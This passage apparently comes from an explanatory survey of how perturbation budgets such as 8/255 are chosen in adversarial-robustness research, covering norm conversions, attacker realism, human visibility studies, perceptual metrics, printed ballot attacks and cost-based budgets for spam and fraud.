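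The 0.3 budget also does not carry over to other data in the same format. Fashion-MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images too, but they show clothing and contain many intermediate greys. *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that a budget of 0.3 makes these images hard even for people to classify.

On CIFAR-10, 8/255 did not become universal at once. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) followed the training method of Mądry and colleagues but used budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 0.314 in L2. For a set of illustrations they used larger budgets, including 0.125 (about 32/255) in L-infinity on CIFAR-10, and remarked that changes of this size could alter an image's true class and would make training impossible. The remark is hard to use as a general rule for when a perturbation might change the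 true label, because their list of these large budgets includes 0.3 on MNIST, a value at which they also trained.

Early work on ImageNet used a larger budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested a range of budgets and kept their later experiments to at most 16/255, because people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks already caused many errors at that size. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, reported that 16/255 had become the norm on ImageNet but argued that it was too large. As an example, they attacked a network they had trained for robustness, using the first image in the ImageNet validation set, a bobsled. The attack removed the curb beside the track and added faint new images to the white background.

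That example also shows why a budget of 16/255 can look acceptable in one photograph and too large in another. A network without special training can fail on changes that look like noise, so the attack doesn't need to alter anything recognisable. When a network resists such changes, the attack has to use its budget to alter something closer to real content. A value that looks harmless in attacks on unprotected networks may therefore be too large for testing robust ones.

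*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, fixed the values now in use. It set budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For ImageNet it set 4/255. It took these thresholds from earlier literature and described them as chosen so that the true label should stay the same. The reason given for 8/255 had changed from similar appearance in 2017 to an unchanged label in 2020.

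Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous justification of the usual L-infinity budget of about 0.03 and found none. They suspect the choice is "purely empirical", and point out that other values would also satisfy the requirement that the perturbation not change the label. That requirement sets only an upper limit, so if 8/255 satisfies it, 7/255 does too.

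Later papers mostly reuse the figure and adjust it when the images are unlike photographs. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 because previous work did. For greyscale images of tissue, it reduces the budget to 3/255 to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats its main comparison at 8/255, with the same overall trends. None of the standard values is based on an estimate of what an attacker can do.

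### Converting a budget from one norm to another

Because RobustBench lists results at 8/255 in L-infinity beside results at 0.5 in L2, it is tempting to treat the two budgets as equally strict. For a change δ made up of n numbers, the norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞

The left and middle terms are equal when the attacker changes a single number. The middle and right terms are equal when he changes all of them by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. A change of 8/255 in every number therefore has L2 length

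55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

which is about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. In the other direction, an attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each number by

0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.009 ≈ 2.3/255

Each budget permits changes that the other forbids. Under the L2 budget, the attacker need not spread the change evenly, so he can change one number by 0.5, about 16 times what the L-infinity budget allows. But he can change at most 254 numbers by 8/255 each, while the L-infinity budget lets him change every number by that much.

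Which budget allows the larger change in score therefore depends on the model. The linear classifier from the previous section has 3,072 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01. If a photograph's score is 0.5 from the threshold, an attack within the L-infinity budget can move the score by up to 0.96, enough to change the label. An attack within the L2 budget can move it by at most 0.5 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.28, which is not enough. If another classifier gives one input number a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, an attack can move its score by only 0.03 within the L-infinity budget, but by 0.5 within the L2 budget.

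The same calculation applies to the usual pairs of budgets for other datasets. The L2 budget of 1.5 for MNIST comes from Tsipras and colleagues. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tests networks at 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1.

| Data | Numbers per image | L-infinity budget | L2 length if every number changes by the full amount | Usual L2 budget | The same L2 budget spread evenly |
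|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 13.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2 | 1.3/255 |

In all three rows, the L-infinity budget permits changes at least three times as long as the L2 budget does. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) nevertheless labels both an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 "medium", and doubles or halves both to form its other levels. The shared label is a convenience, and the two budgets are not equivalent.

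Unlike an L-infinity budget, an L2 budget depends on the size of the image. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing every number by the same amount produces seven times the L2 length. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is therefore equivalent to 3.5 on ImageNet. The usual ImageNet value of 2 is a little over half of that, roughly in line with the drop in the L-infinity budget from 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 4/255 on ImageNet.

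On MNIST, the L2 length of a change is, alone, a poor guide to whether the correct label still applies. Mądry and colleagues tested their network with L2 changes of up to 4.5 and noted that such changes could confuse even a person. Their L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows changes with almost twice that L2 length, yet the digit remains readable if the change is a faint grey over the whole image. An attacker with an L2 budget can erase part of a stroke with a shorter change.

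### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

The dispute so far has been about which perturbation limit best represents visibility or an unchanged label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether attackers face such a limit at all. They found well over fifty papers on defences that give the attacker a randomly drawn input and allow changes only within a norm limit. They looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none.

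The attackers they describe work under looser limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A person banned from a building who tries to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard has to look unsuspicious, but does not have to resemble an earlier photograph. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can write the whole message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. In these cases a subtler attack may work for longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who cannot be subtle will use a larger change.

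Gilmer and colleagues also examined the motivating examples in defence papers. The most common is a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Malware authors also have no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious program and change as few of its features as possible.

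Even if an attacker did need an indistinguishable change, a norm would be a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large change in every norm. Raising ε enough to include the shift would also allow changes that anyone can see.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who may choose the starting image can skip the perturbation and submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack. Users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog, had done much the same and posted their successes on Twitter, with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

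Adversarial training can make this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary test images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. An attacker trying random test images would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the normally trained network and about 8 in the adversarially trained one.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagreed with this part. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them at will and use them against several models. With FGSM, an attacker can make a model misclassify almost any image by computing one gradient, whereas the test set attack only finds images the model already misclassifies. His objection is strong when the attacker needs a particular image to get past the model, but weak when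 any image will do.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity budget. They required only that the digit stay recognisable. One attack altered the background freely but left the pen strokes and a two-pixel margin around them unchanged, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network and took a median of six queries to cause an error. Both attacks make changes so large that a norm budget wide enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so no choice of ε could have brought them into the standard test.

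### Necessary but not sufficient

Carlini, Goodfellow, Mądry and colleagues concede that norm limits do not match real threats, but argue that a model that fails against norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules for the attacker too. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

The logic is sound when a realistic attacker can make every change the norm-limited one can. If he may make any change that keeps the object recognisable, and every change within ε does, then he can also cause any error found within the budget. The second condition fails for images that have another class within 8/255, and the model may not be at fault for errors on those images at the standard budget. The attacker must also be able to make the change. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel exactly, but a sign classifier that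 fails at 4/255 might still withstand someone with a can of paint, who lacks that precision. The word "almost" in the claim by Carlini and colleagues covers such cases.

Robustness within a budget is not sufficient for robustness in general, since the background and line attacks defeat a network that does well within its budget. Galloway and colleagues add that slight extensions of the threat model made the same defence perform worse on MNIST than an undefended network. It was weak against changes such as adding a constant to every pixel and rotating the digit by 20 degrees before the attack. Improving robustness within a budget can therefore reduce other kinds of robustness. However, Croce and colleagues cite work in which training against norm-limited changes improved robustness to kinds of change not included in the training. Whether robustness carries over seems to depend on the kind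 of change.

The other defence of norm limits is that they make methods comparable. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm-limited problem in 2014 to be a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would apply more widely. Rando and colleagues still say that norm limits let researchers compare methods quantitatively. RobustBench is evidence for this, with more than 120 evaluations at fixed budgets. Its leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had about 66.6% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% at the same budget in 2017, but against a different set of attacks.

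Researchers can compare defences using any shared budget within a sensible range, so copied budgets have served the field almost as well as justified ones. A security claim also requires evidence that the budget matches the limits on an attacker. Galloway and colleagues warn that comparing defences at a single budget rewards researchers for fitting them to one threat model.

Carlini and colleagues also give two reasons for studying robustness that don't depend on such an attacker. Worst-case tests can reveal rare failures that random tests miss, and the gap between people and models measures progress in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this and suggest presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

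Where security is the aim, Goodfellow proposed weighing robustness against ordinary accuracy by how often attackers appear. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers who keep to the budget, and all errors are equally costly, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary images + p × robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under their 20-step PGD attack. If their normally trained network, which scored 95.2% on ordinary images, fails on every attacked image, then adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. Both thresholds depend on the attack used to measure robust accuracy. If a stronger attack lowered the 45.8% to 30%, the 15% threshold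 would rise to about 21%.

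## Do people notice perturbations of the standard sizes, and does the correct label survive them?

Testing whether people notice a perturbation requires a different experiment from testing whether the correct label stays the same. Three recent studies tested whether people notice perturbations of 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, and their results differ widely.

### Three experiments on visibility

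Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through the study-recruitment website Prolific. They first showed each person an original photograph and one altered by 8/255, then another original and one altered by only 1/255 to warn them that alterations can be hard to see. Each participant then judged whether each of 50 bird pictures, all 224 by 224 pixels, had been altered. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

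Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they noticed most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of changes of 8/255. A general tendency to answer "altered" cannot explain the 80%, even though four-fifths of the pictures were altered, because it would have led participants to flag the 1/255 changes too.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. They consider smaller budgets more dangerous, especially where a person works alongside the model and could spot an odd picture. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training identified 73.7% of the birds correctly, but only 0.15% when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 1/255. An attacker therefore doesn't need a visible change to fool an unprotected network. Larger budgets matter mainly for testing networks with some protection, such as the adversarially trained version,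 which scored 34.6% on unaltered photographs, 27.8% at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255.

In another study, participants missed most alterations even at 16/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attack computes its changes on openly available models and transfers them to commercial ones. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered photographs in random order and labelled each as altered or unaltered. Averaged over ten groups, they identified 27.4% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

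Counting both altered and unaltered pictures, these participants were right about 60% of the time at 8/255 and 70% at 16/255, against 50% for guessing. Tossing a coin would identify 50% of the altered pictures, but it would also wrongly flag half of the unaltered ones. The participants were reluctant to call anything altered, and at 8/255 they flagged only 6.9% of the unaltered pictures.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, showed viewers each altered picture beside its original. Their attack is meant to protect people by altering photographs of their faces so that an image generator trained on them produces poor likenesses. At each budget, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of photographs and said which one had been altered or that the two were the same. They were right 35.0% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255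 and 88.3% at 16/255.

Xu and colleagues treat the 35% as chance, since a person who picks one of three answers at random will be right a third of the time. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would score 0%. Suppose the volunteers answered "the same" for 60% of pairs, picked the altered picture for 35% and picked the original for 5%. When they chose a picture, they would have been right seven times out of eight, which is far better than guessing. The 35% alone therefore does not show that changes of 4/255 were invisible.

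| Study | What viewers judged | Correct by guessing | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single bird photographs, altered or not | 50% | More than half | More than 80% | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single photographs, altered or not | 50% | Not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | A face photograph beside its original | 33% | 35.0% | 60.8% | 88.3% |

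The first two rows give the share of altered pictures that viewers identified. The last gives the share of pairs they judged correctly.

### Why the results differ

Comparison with the original probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows. Faint grain in a single photograph could come from the camera, but it stands out beside a clean copy. The bird study falls between these two designs. Participants judged one picture at a time, but each photograph appeared in five versions, so they could compare a version with others they remembered. They had also seen examples of what to look for.

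How noticeable a perturbation is also depends on the attack. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half the pictures were altered, when in fact all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from another called SSA-CWA, and about 30% each from M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor. Because everyone had to choose 20 of the 40, these figures average about 50% however visible the changes were, so they rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would detect each one.

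Part of this difference comes from how much of the budget each attack uses. AnyAttack changed pixel values by 0.054 on average, close to the limit of 0.063 (16/255), while M-Attack-V2 changed them by 0.038. The pattern of the change must also affect how visible it is, because SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack but participants picked it much less often.

Image size may partly explain the high detection rate for birds. Xu and colleagues used high-resolution photographs, while Redgrave and Czajka resized theirs to 224 by 224 pixels. When two images are displayed at the same size, the one with fewer pixels has larger pixels, so its noise looks coarser. None of the three studies varied image size, attack and comparison separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

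They also don't show how visible a perturbation of 8/255 is on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* put the limit of visibility on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, based on its researchers' own judgement. On larger photographs, viewers who know that a picture may be altered can often detect a perturbation of 8/255. People who have no reason to look for changes would presumably notice less, and in many systems nobody looks at the input.

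### Perceptual distances: SSIM and LPIPS

Experiments with viewers are slow and expensive, so many papers instead report a computed distance between the original and altered pictures, most commonly SSIM or LPIPS.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. It equals 1 for identical pictures and falls as they diverge. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered picture, the formula is

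SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009.

The same perturbation can therefore score very differently in different parts of a picture. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels in a window by 8/255 and lowers the other half by 8/255, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. Average brightness stays the same, and the variance rises by (8/255)², or about 0.00098. In a perfectly flat patch of sky the original variance is zero, so SSIM is

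0.0009 / (0.00098 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.48

In a window of feathers with a variance of 0.04, the same change gives about 0.99. This matches experience, since noise is easier to see on a plain background.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures using a neural network trained to recognise images. It takes the squared differences between the network's internal responses to the two pictures at several layers and adds them into one number, giving some more weight than others. The weights in that sum come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

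In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) examined an attack at 8/255 that leaves a vision-language model's answer unchanged but shifts how confident the model appears to be in it. They used both measures to compare the altered pictures with two ordinary edits: resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels and stretching it back to its original size.

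| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS (0 = identical) | Mean SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

On LPIPS, the attack changes a picture almost as much as the two-pixel crop does, while on SSIM it is much closer to the JPEG. Most people would miss the crop, but it gets the worst score on both measures because it moves the edges in the picture slightly out of line with the original. A high distance can come from a shift that viewers overlook or from noise that they notice, so the LPIPS result doesn't show that the attack is no easier to see than the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't claim that their changes are invisible, and they report that a minority of their altered pictures look different on close inspection.

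LPIPS also varies widely between pictures. Across the four models and three sets of questions that they tested, the mean stayed between 0.051 and 0.080, but single pictures reached 0.385. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a collection of pictures altered to fool detectors of AI-generated images, has a mean close to 0.385 at a budget four times as large. Its mean LPIPS is 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while its mean SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and then 0.47.

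These figures are useful for comparing attacks on the same pictures, or for showing that distortion grows with the budget. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that a low LPIPS indicates low measured distortion but does not establish that people cannot see the change. Neither measure has a threshold below which changes become invisible. LPIPS has the further weakness that it relies on a neural network, and changes too small for people to see can have a large effect on such networks.

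Neither measure can establish that the original label is still correct, either. For example, closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8 but leaves most of the image unchanged.

### When the correct label changes but the model's answer does not

Participants in the visibility studies judged whether a picture had been altered, not what it showed. If a change within the budget alters the correct label, a model can err by keeping its original answer. Such an input is called an invariance-based adversarial example. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the model's answer changes but the correct label does not.

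Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such examples from MNIST digits. Their method, which needs no access to a model, searches the training data for a similar-looking digit of another class and alters the first digit towards it within the budget. When people labelled the results, they read some of the altered digits as a different number, but adversarially trained networks still gave the original answer. Networks with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the output, did the same, and for those digits the guarantee ensured that their answer was wrong.

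These results weaken the argument that a large budget on MNIST is safe because rounding pixel values would still recover the original digit. People do not round when they read, so they see a faint new stroke beside a faded old one and may read a different digit.

Suppose an image x shows a 3, and an image x′ within the budget looks to people like an 8. The test keeps the label of the original image, so a model must answer "3" for both to count as robust at x, even though that answer is wrong for x′. A model that answers "3" for x and "8" for x′ agrees with people on both, but the evaluator records an error if an attack finds x′.

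Suppose a share q of the test images can be altered within the budget so that people would label them differently. A model that agreed with people on every image would then have a true robust accuracy of 1 − q, or 90% if q is 10%. With the same q, a model with a true robust accuracy of 95% must repeat the old label on the altered versions of at least half of those images.

Adversarial training pushes models towards this kind of error because it keeps the original labels on perturbed images. If training produces x′, the network learns to call an 8 a 3. Ordinary test images may not reveal the problem, since they can all be clear examples of their class. Tramèr and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust. A model that relies on such a feature can classify the test images correctly and still miss a change that people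 would regard as decisive.

### How high can a score at 8/255 go?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that their best network reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. In a small experiment, they then asked people to label altered images that had fooled the network. From the answers, they estimated that even people would score only about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels.

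They also reached a similar estimate without human labels. They measured how robust accuracy changes with network size and with the amount and quality of training data, then fitted curves to the results. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the curves extrapolate far beyond 74%, and the human estimate rests on a small number of judgements about attacks on one network.

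If the estimate is roughly right, the 74% network was about 16 points below human performance at this budget, though 26 points below a perfect score. A network could score above 90% by keeping the original label on images that people would now label differently, but that would not make it more accurate.

The ceiling for a network that agrees with people could also be lower than 90%. AutoAttack searches for changes that fool a particular network, and changes the correct label only incidentally. A search for changes that alter what people see, or an attack on a more human-like network, might find more test images that can lose their correct label within 8/255. Qin and colleagues' bobsled photograph, in which an attack on a robust network removed part of the track's edge, suggests how an attack could change what people see.

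Leaving out the images whose labels have changed gives a fairer picture of a network, but probably overstates its robust accuracy. Of 1,000 test images, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues withstands the attacks on about 740 and fails on 260. If people would label all 740 correctly, the 90% estimate implies that about 100 of the 260 failures have lost their original label. Without those 100, the network's score is 740 out of 900, or 82%. This is probably too high because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has found an error. For some of the 100 images, a longer search might have found a different change that fools the network and leaves the label intact.

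## How is the budget set when the input is not a digital photograph?

An attacker can set every pixel of a digital photograph exactly. Other inputs pass through a printer or camera before reaching the model, or have no pixels at all, so researchers have had to limit the attacker in other ways.

### Printed ballots

In most US elections, voters fill in a bubble on a paper ballot, and a machine decides whether each bubble is blank or marked. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) considered what could happen if a machine-learning model made that decision and an attacker controlled a ballot printer. The attacker prints faint noise in the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that the bubble looks blank to the voter but the model classifies it as marked.

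This threat model suits a norm limit unusually well. Gilmer and colleagues had found no real system in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can see, but here a voter holding the ballot might notice a grey bubble. The attacker also can't choose the starting image. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Busting the Paper Ballot* that white-box access is plausible because US voting-system guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. They add that all the bubbles on a ballot should look identical, so the attacker can reuse one successful pattern. The threat is still hypothetical, since both studies attacked common models rather than any known to be in a voting machine.

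A small number of altered ballots can decide a close race. Suppose 46% of voters choose the leading candidate, 44% choose the attacker's candidate and 10% leave the race blank. Altering a ballot turns a blank into a vote for the attacker's candidate, and a vote for the leader into a double vote, which Kamal and colleagues assume officials discard. The leader's average margin on altered ballots therefore goes from +2 points to −54, a shift of 56 points, so altering 0.02/0.56, or 3.6%, of all ballots produces a tie on average. In their model, with 100,000 voters, altering about 4.4% of ballots gives the attacker a 95% chance of winning.

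That calculation assumes the noise always works. If it worked on only 5% of altered ballots and the attacker altered all of them, the margin would shift by 0.05 × 56 = 2.8 points, still enough to change the result. Mahmood and colleagues note that a 5% success rate, very low by the standards of image research, can change the outcome of some races. But a hand count would reveal the error, and an unusual number of double votes might prompt one.

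#### How six experts set the budgets

Ballots had no customary budget like the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Kamal and colleagues therefore printed altered ballot bubbles at six strengths for each of six attacks on four models, and showed examples to six US election-security experts. For each attack and model, the experts chose a strength they considered unnoticeable. The researchers then used the most common answer for each attack as the budget for all four models.

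The models were a linear support vector machine (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and CaiT, a vision transformer. For each combination of model, attack and strength, Kamal and colleagues attacked 1,000 bubbles that the model had classified correctly, half of them blank and half filled. With four models, six attacks and six strengths, this produced 144,000 printed and scanned examples. The table gives attack success rates at the chosen budgets, first on screen and then on paper.

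| Attack and budget | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 50.0% / 41.7% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.0% |
| L1, 20 | 50.0% / 39.7% | 50.0% / 29.2% | 100% / 2.9% | 50.1% / 49.9% |
| L2, 2 | 50.0% / 44.8% | 100% / 5.4% | 100% / 1.1% | 50.2% / 49.7% |
| L0, 1 pixel | 0% / 0% | 11.1% / 0% | 0.2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| L0 and L-infinity, 20 pixels by 64/255 each | 0% / 4.0% | 46.3% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% | 0.3% / 8.1% |
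| L0, 1 pixel, with smaller changes in flat areas | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 0.1% | 44.2% / 2.5% | 7.0% / 3.7% |
| Unaltered bubbles misread on paper | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

A 50% error rate often means that the model misread every blank bubble and no filled ones, so an attacker who alters only blank bubbles would succeed every time. For printed bubbles, differences of two or three percentage points mean little, because the model misread some attacked bubbles less often than unaltered ones.

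Pooling the votes hides large differences between models. For CaiT, no expert chose an L-infinity budget above 8/255 or an L1 budget above 4, but the study used 16/255 and 20. At the experts' upper limits, the success rates on paper fall from 46.0% to 3.0% for L-infinity and from 49.9% to 25.4% for L1. Across all four models, 13 of the 24 votes on the L1 budget were for less than 20. The votes also record opinions about sample pictures and do not measure how often the voters would spot the noise.

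#### Why the strongest attacks changed on paper

On screen, the L-infinity and L2 attacks fooled both convolutional networks on every image. When the images were printed on paper, the L-infinity attack never fooled either network, and Kamal and colleagues found that L1 was the strongest attack on every model except the SVM.

Printing and scanning greatly increase the change an attacker needs. Against ResNet-20, the L-infinity attack succeeded on 60% of digital images at 4/255, but after printing and scanning it succeeded on only 1% at 32/255 and 44% at 64/255. A printer produces grey by scattering black dots, so a faint pattern spread over the whole bubble may be lost in printing. An L1 budget of 20 lets the attacker turn 20 of the 2,000 pixels from white to black, and such concentrated changes may survive printing better. The researchers also passed every scan through a network trained to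 remove printing noise, which may have removed some of the attacker's noise.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately. Kamal and colleagues used three measures, including SSIM, to compare the noise before and after printing, but none predicted which attacks would succeed. The printer actually reproduced L1 noise less faithfully than L-infinity noise on all three measures.

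The evidence for ranking L1 first is also weak. On ResNet-20, its 2.9% success rate is barely above the error rate on unaltered bubbles, and on CaiT it beat L2 by two images in 1,000. It led clearly only on VGG-16, but at the budgets experts most often chose for that model (8 for L1, 2 for L2 and 32/255 for L-infinity), the printed attacks succeeded 5.6%, 5.4% and 4.0% of the time, respectively. The effect of printing is much better supported than any ranking of the norms.

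The printed images were computed for the screen. An attacker who simulated the printer and scanner while computing the noise might fool the model more often, so the robust accuracy measured on the printed images is only an upper bound.

### Budgets based on cost

Early work on spam filters limited the attacker by what an attack was worth to him. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave every change to a message a price and the spammer a gain for getting the message delivered. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter:

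minimise the total price of the changes, subject to the filter accepting the message

The attacker changes a message only if the changes cost less in total than he gains from it. His gain is therefore the budget, and a more profitable message justifies more changes.

In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues set the gain at 20. If adding a word costs 1, the spammer can add up to 20 words. They also tested a cost of 0.1 per added character, which allows up to 200 characters, and a cost of 1 for replacing a word with a synonym. The target was a naive Bayes filter, a linear classifier. Of 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when the spammers changed nothing, all 481 when they added words, 477 when they added characters and 408 when they used synonyms.

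A second filter, designed to account for the spammer's best strategy, missed 93, 94 and 164 spam messages in the same three attacks. This filter was given his exact prices and gain. Dalvi and colleagues chose the gain of 20 for the experiment rather than deriving it from spammers' earnings. A cost-based budget has a clearer meaning than 8/255, but someone still has to estimate it.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured the lowest cost of getting past a filter instead of fixing a budget in advance. They started from the message x* that the spammer would most like to send, and defined the cost of a different message x as

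a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

Each xᵢ is a feature of the message, such as whether a certain word appears, and aᵢ is the weight given to changing it. This is an L1 norm with a separate weight for each feature. Removing the product's name, for example, damages a sales pitch more than removing most other words, so that change should have a larger weight. If all the weights are 1 and the features only record whether words are present, the sum is the number of words changed.

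Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let the attacker see only which test messages were blocked. The median attack changed 10 to 12 words against one filter and 23 to 34 against the other, depending on the attacker's word list. These medians exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attack found no useful word to start from. The attacker also needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries, so a complete budget would have to account for queries as well as changed words.

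### Fraud and other tabular data

Banks and insurers often run models on tables with columns such as payment amount and device type. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that visibility is the wrong limit for such data. In their example, a fraudster wants to get a $200 payment from an Android phone past a fraud detector. It is unclear whether changing the amount to $201 is "imperceptible", and the question makes even less sense for changing the device to an iPhone. But getting access to an iPhone costs money, and the fraudster can compare that cost with the proceeds.

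They replace the norm with a cost function c, so that the limit becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original row, x′ the altered one and ε may be an amount of money. Unlike a norm, c can make raising a value dearer than lowering it. Kireev and colleagues also consider an attacker who requires a minimum profit τ (tau) from each attack. If success brings in g(x), he can spend up to

ε(x) = g(x) − τ

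A fraudster who wants at least $50 in profit would spend up to $150 on a $200 fraud and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one. A defence trained with the same cost limit for every row of data can therefore protect the wrong cases. In experiments, such defences could reduce robustness against attackers who valued some rows more than others.

Kireev and colleagues count as an attack any feasible change within the budget that achieves the attacker's goal, even if it changes the correct label. Their attacks therefore include more than adversarial examples in the sense used so far. The defender doesn't need to know the exact costs, because a model that resists attacks when the costs are underestimated will also resist them when the costs are higher.

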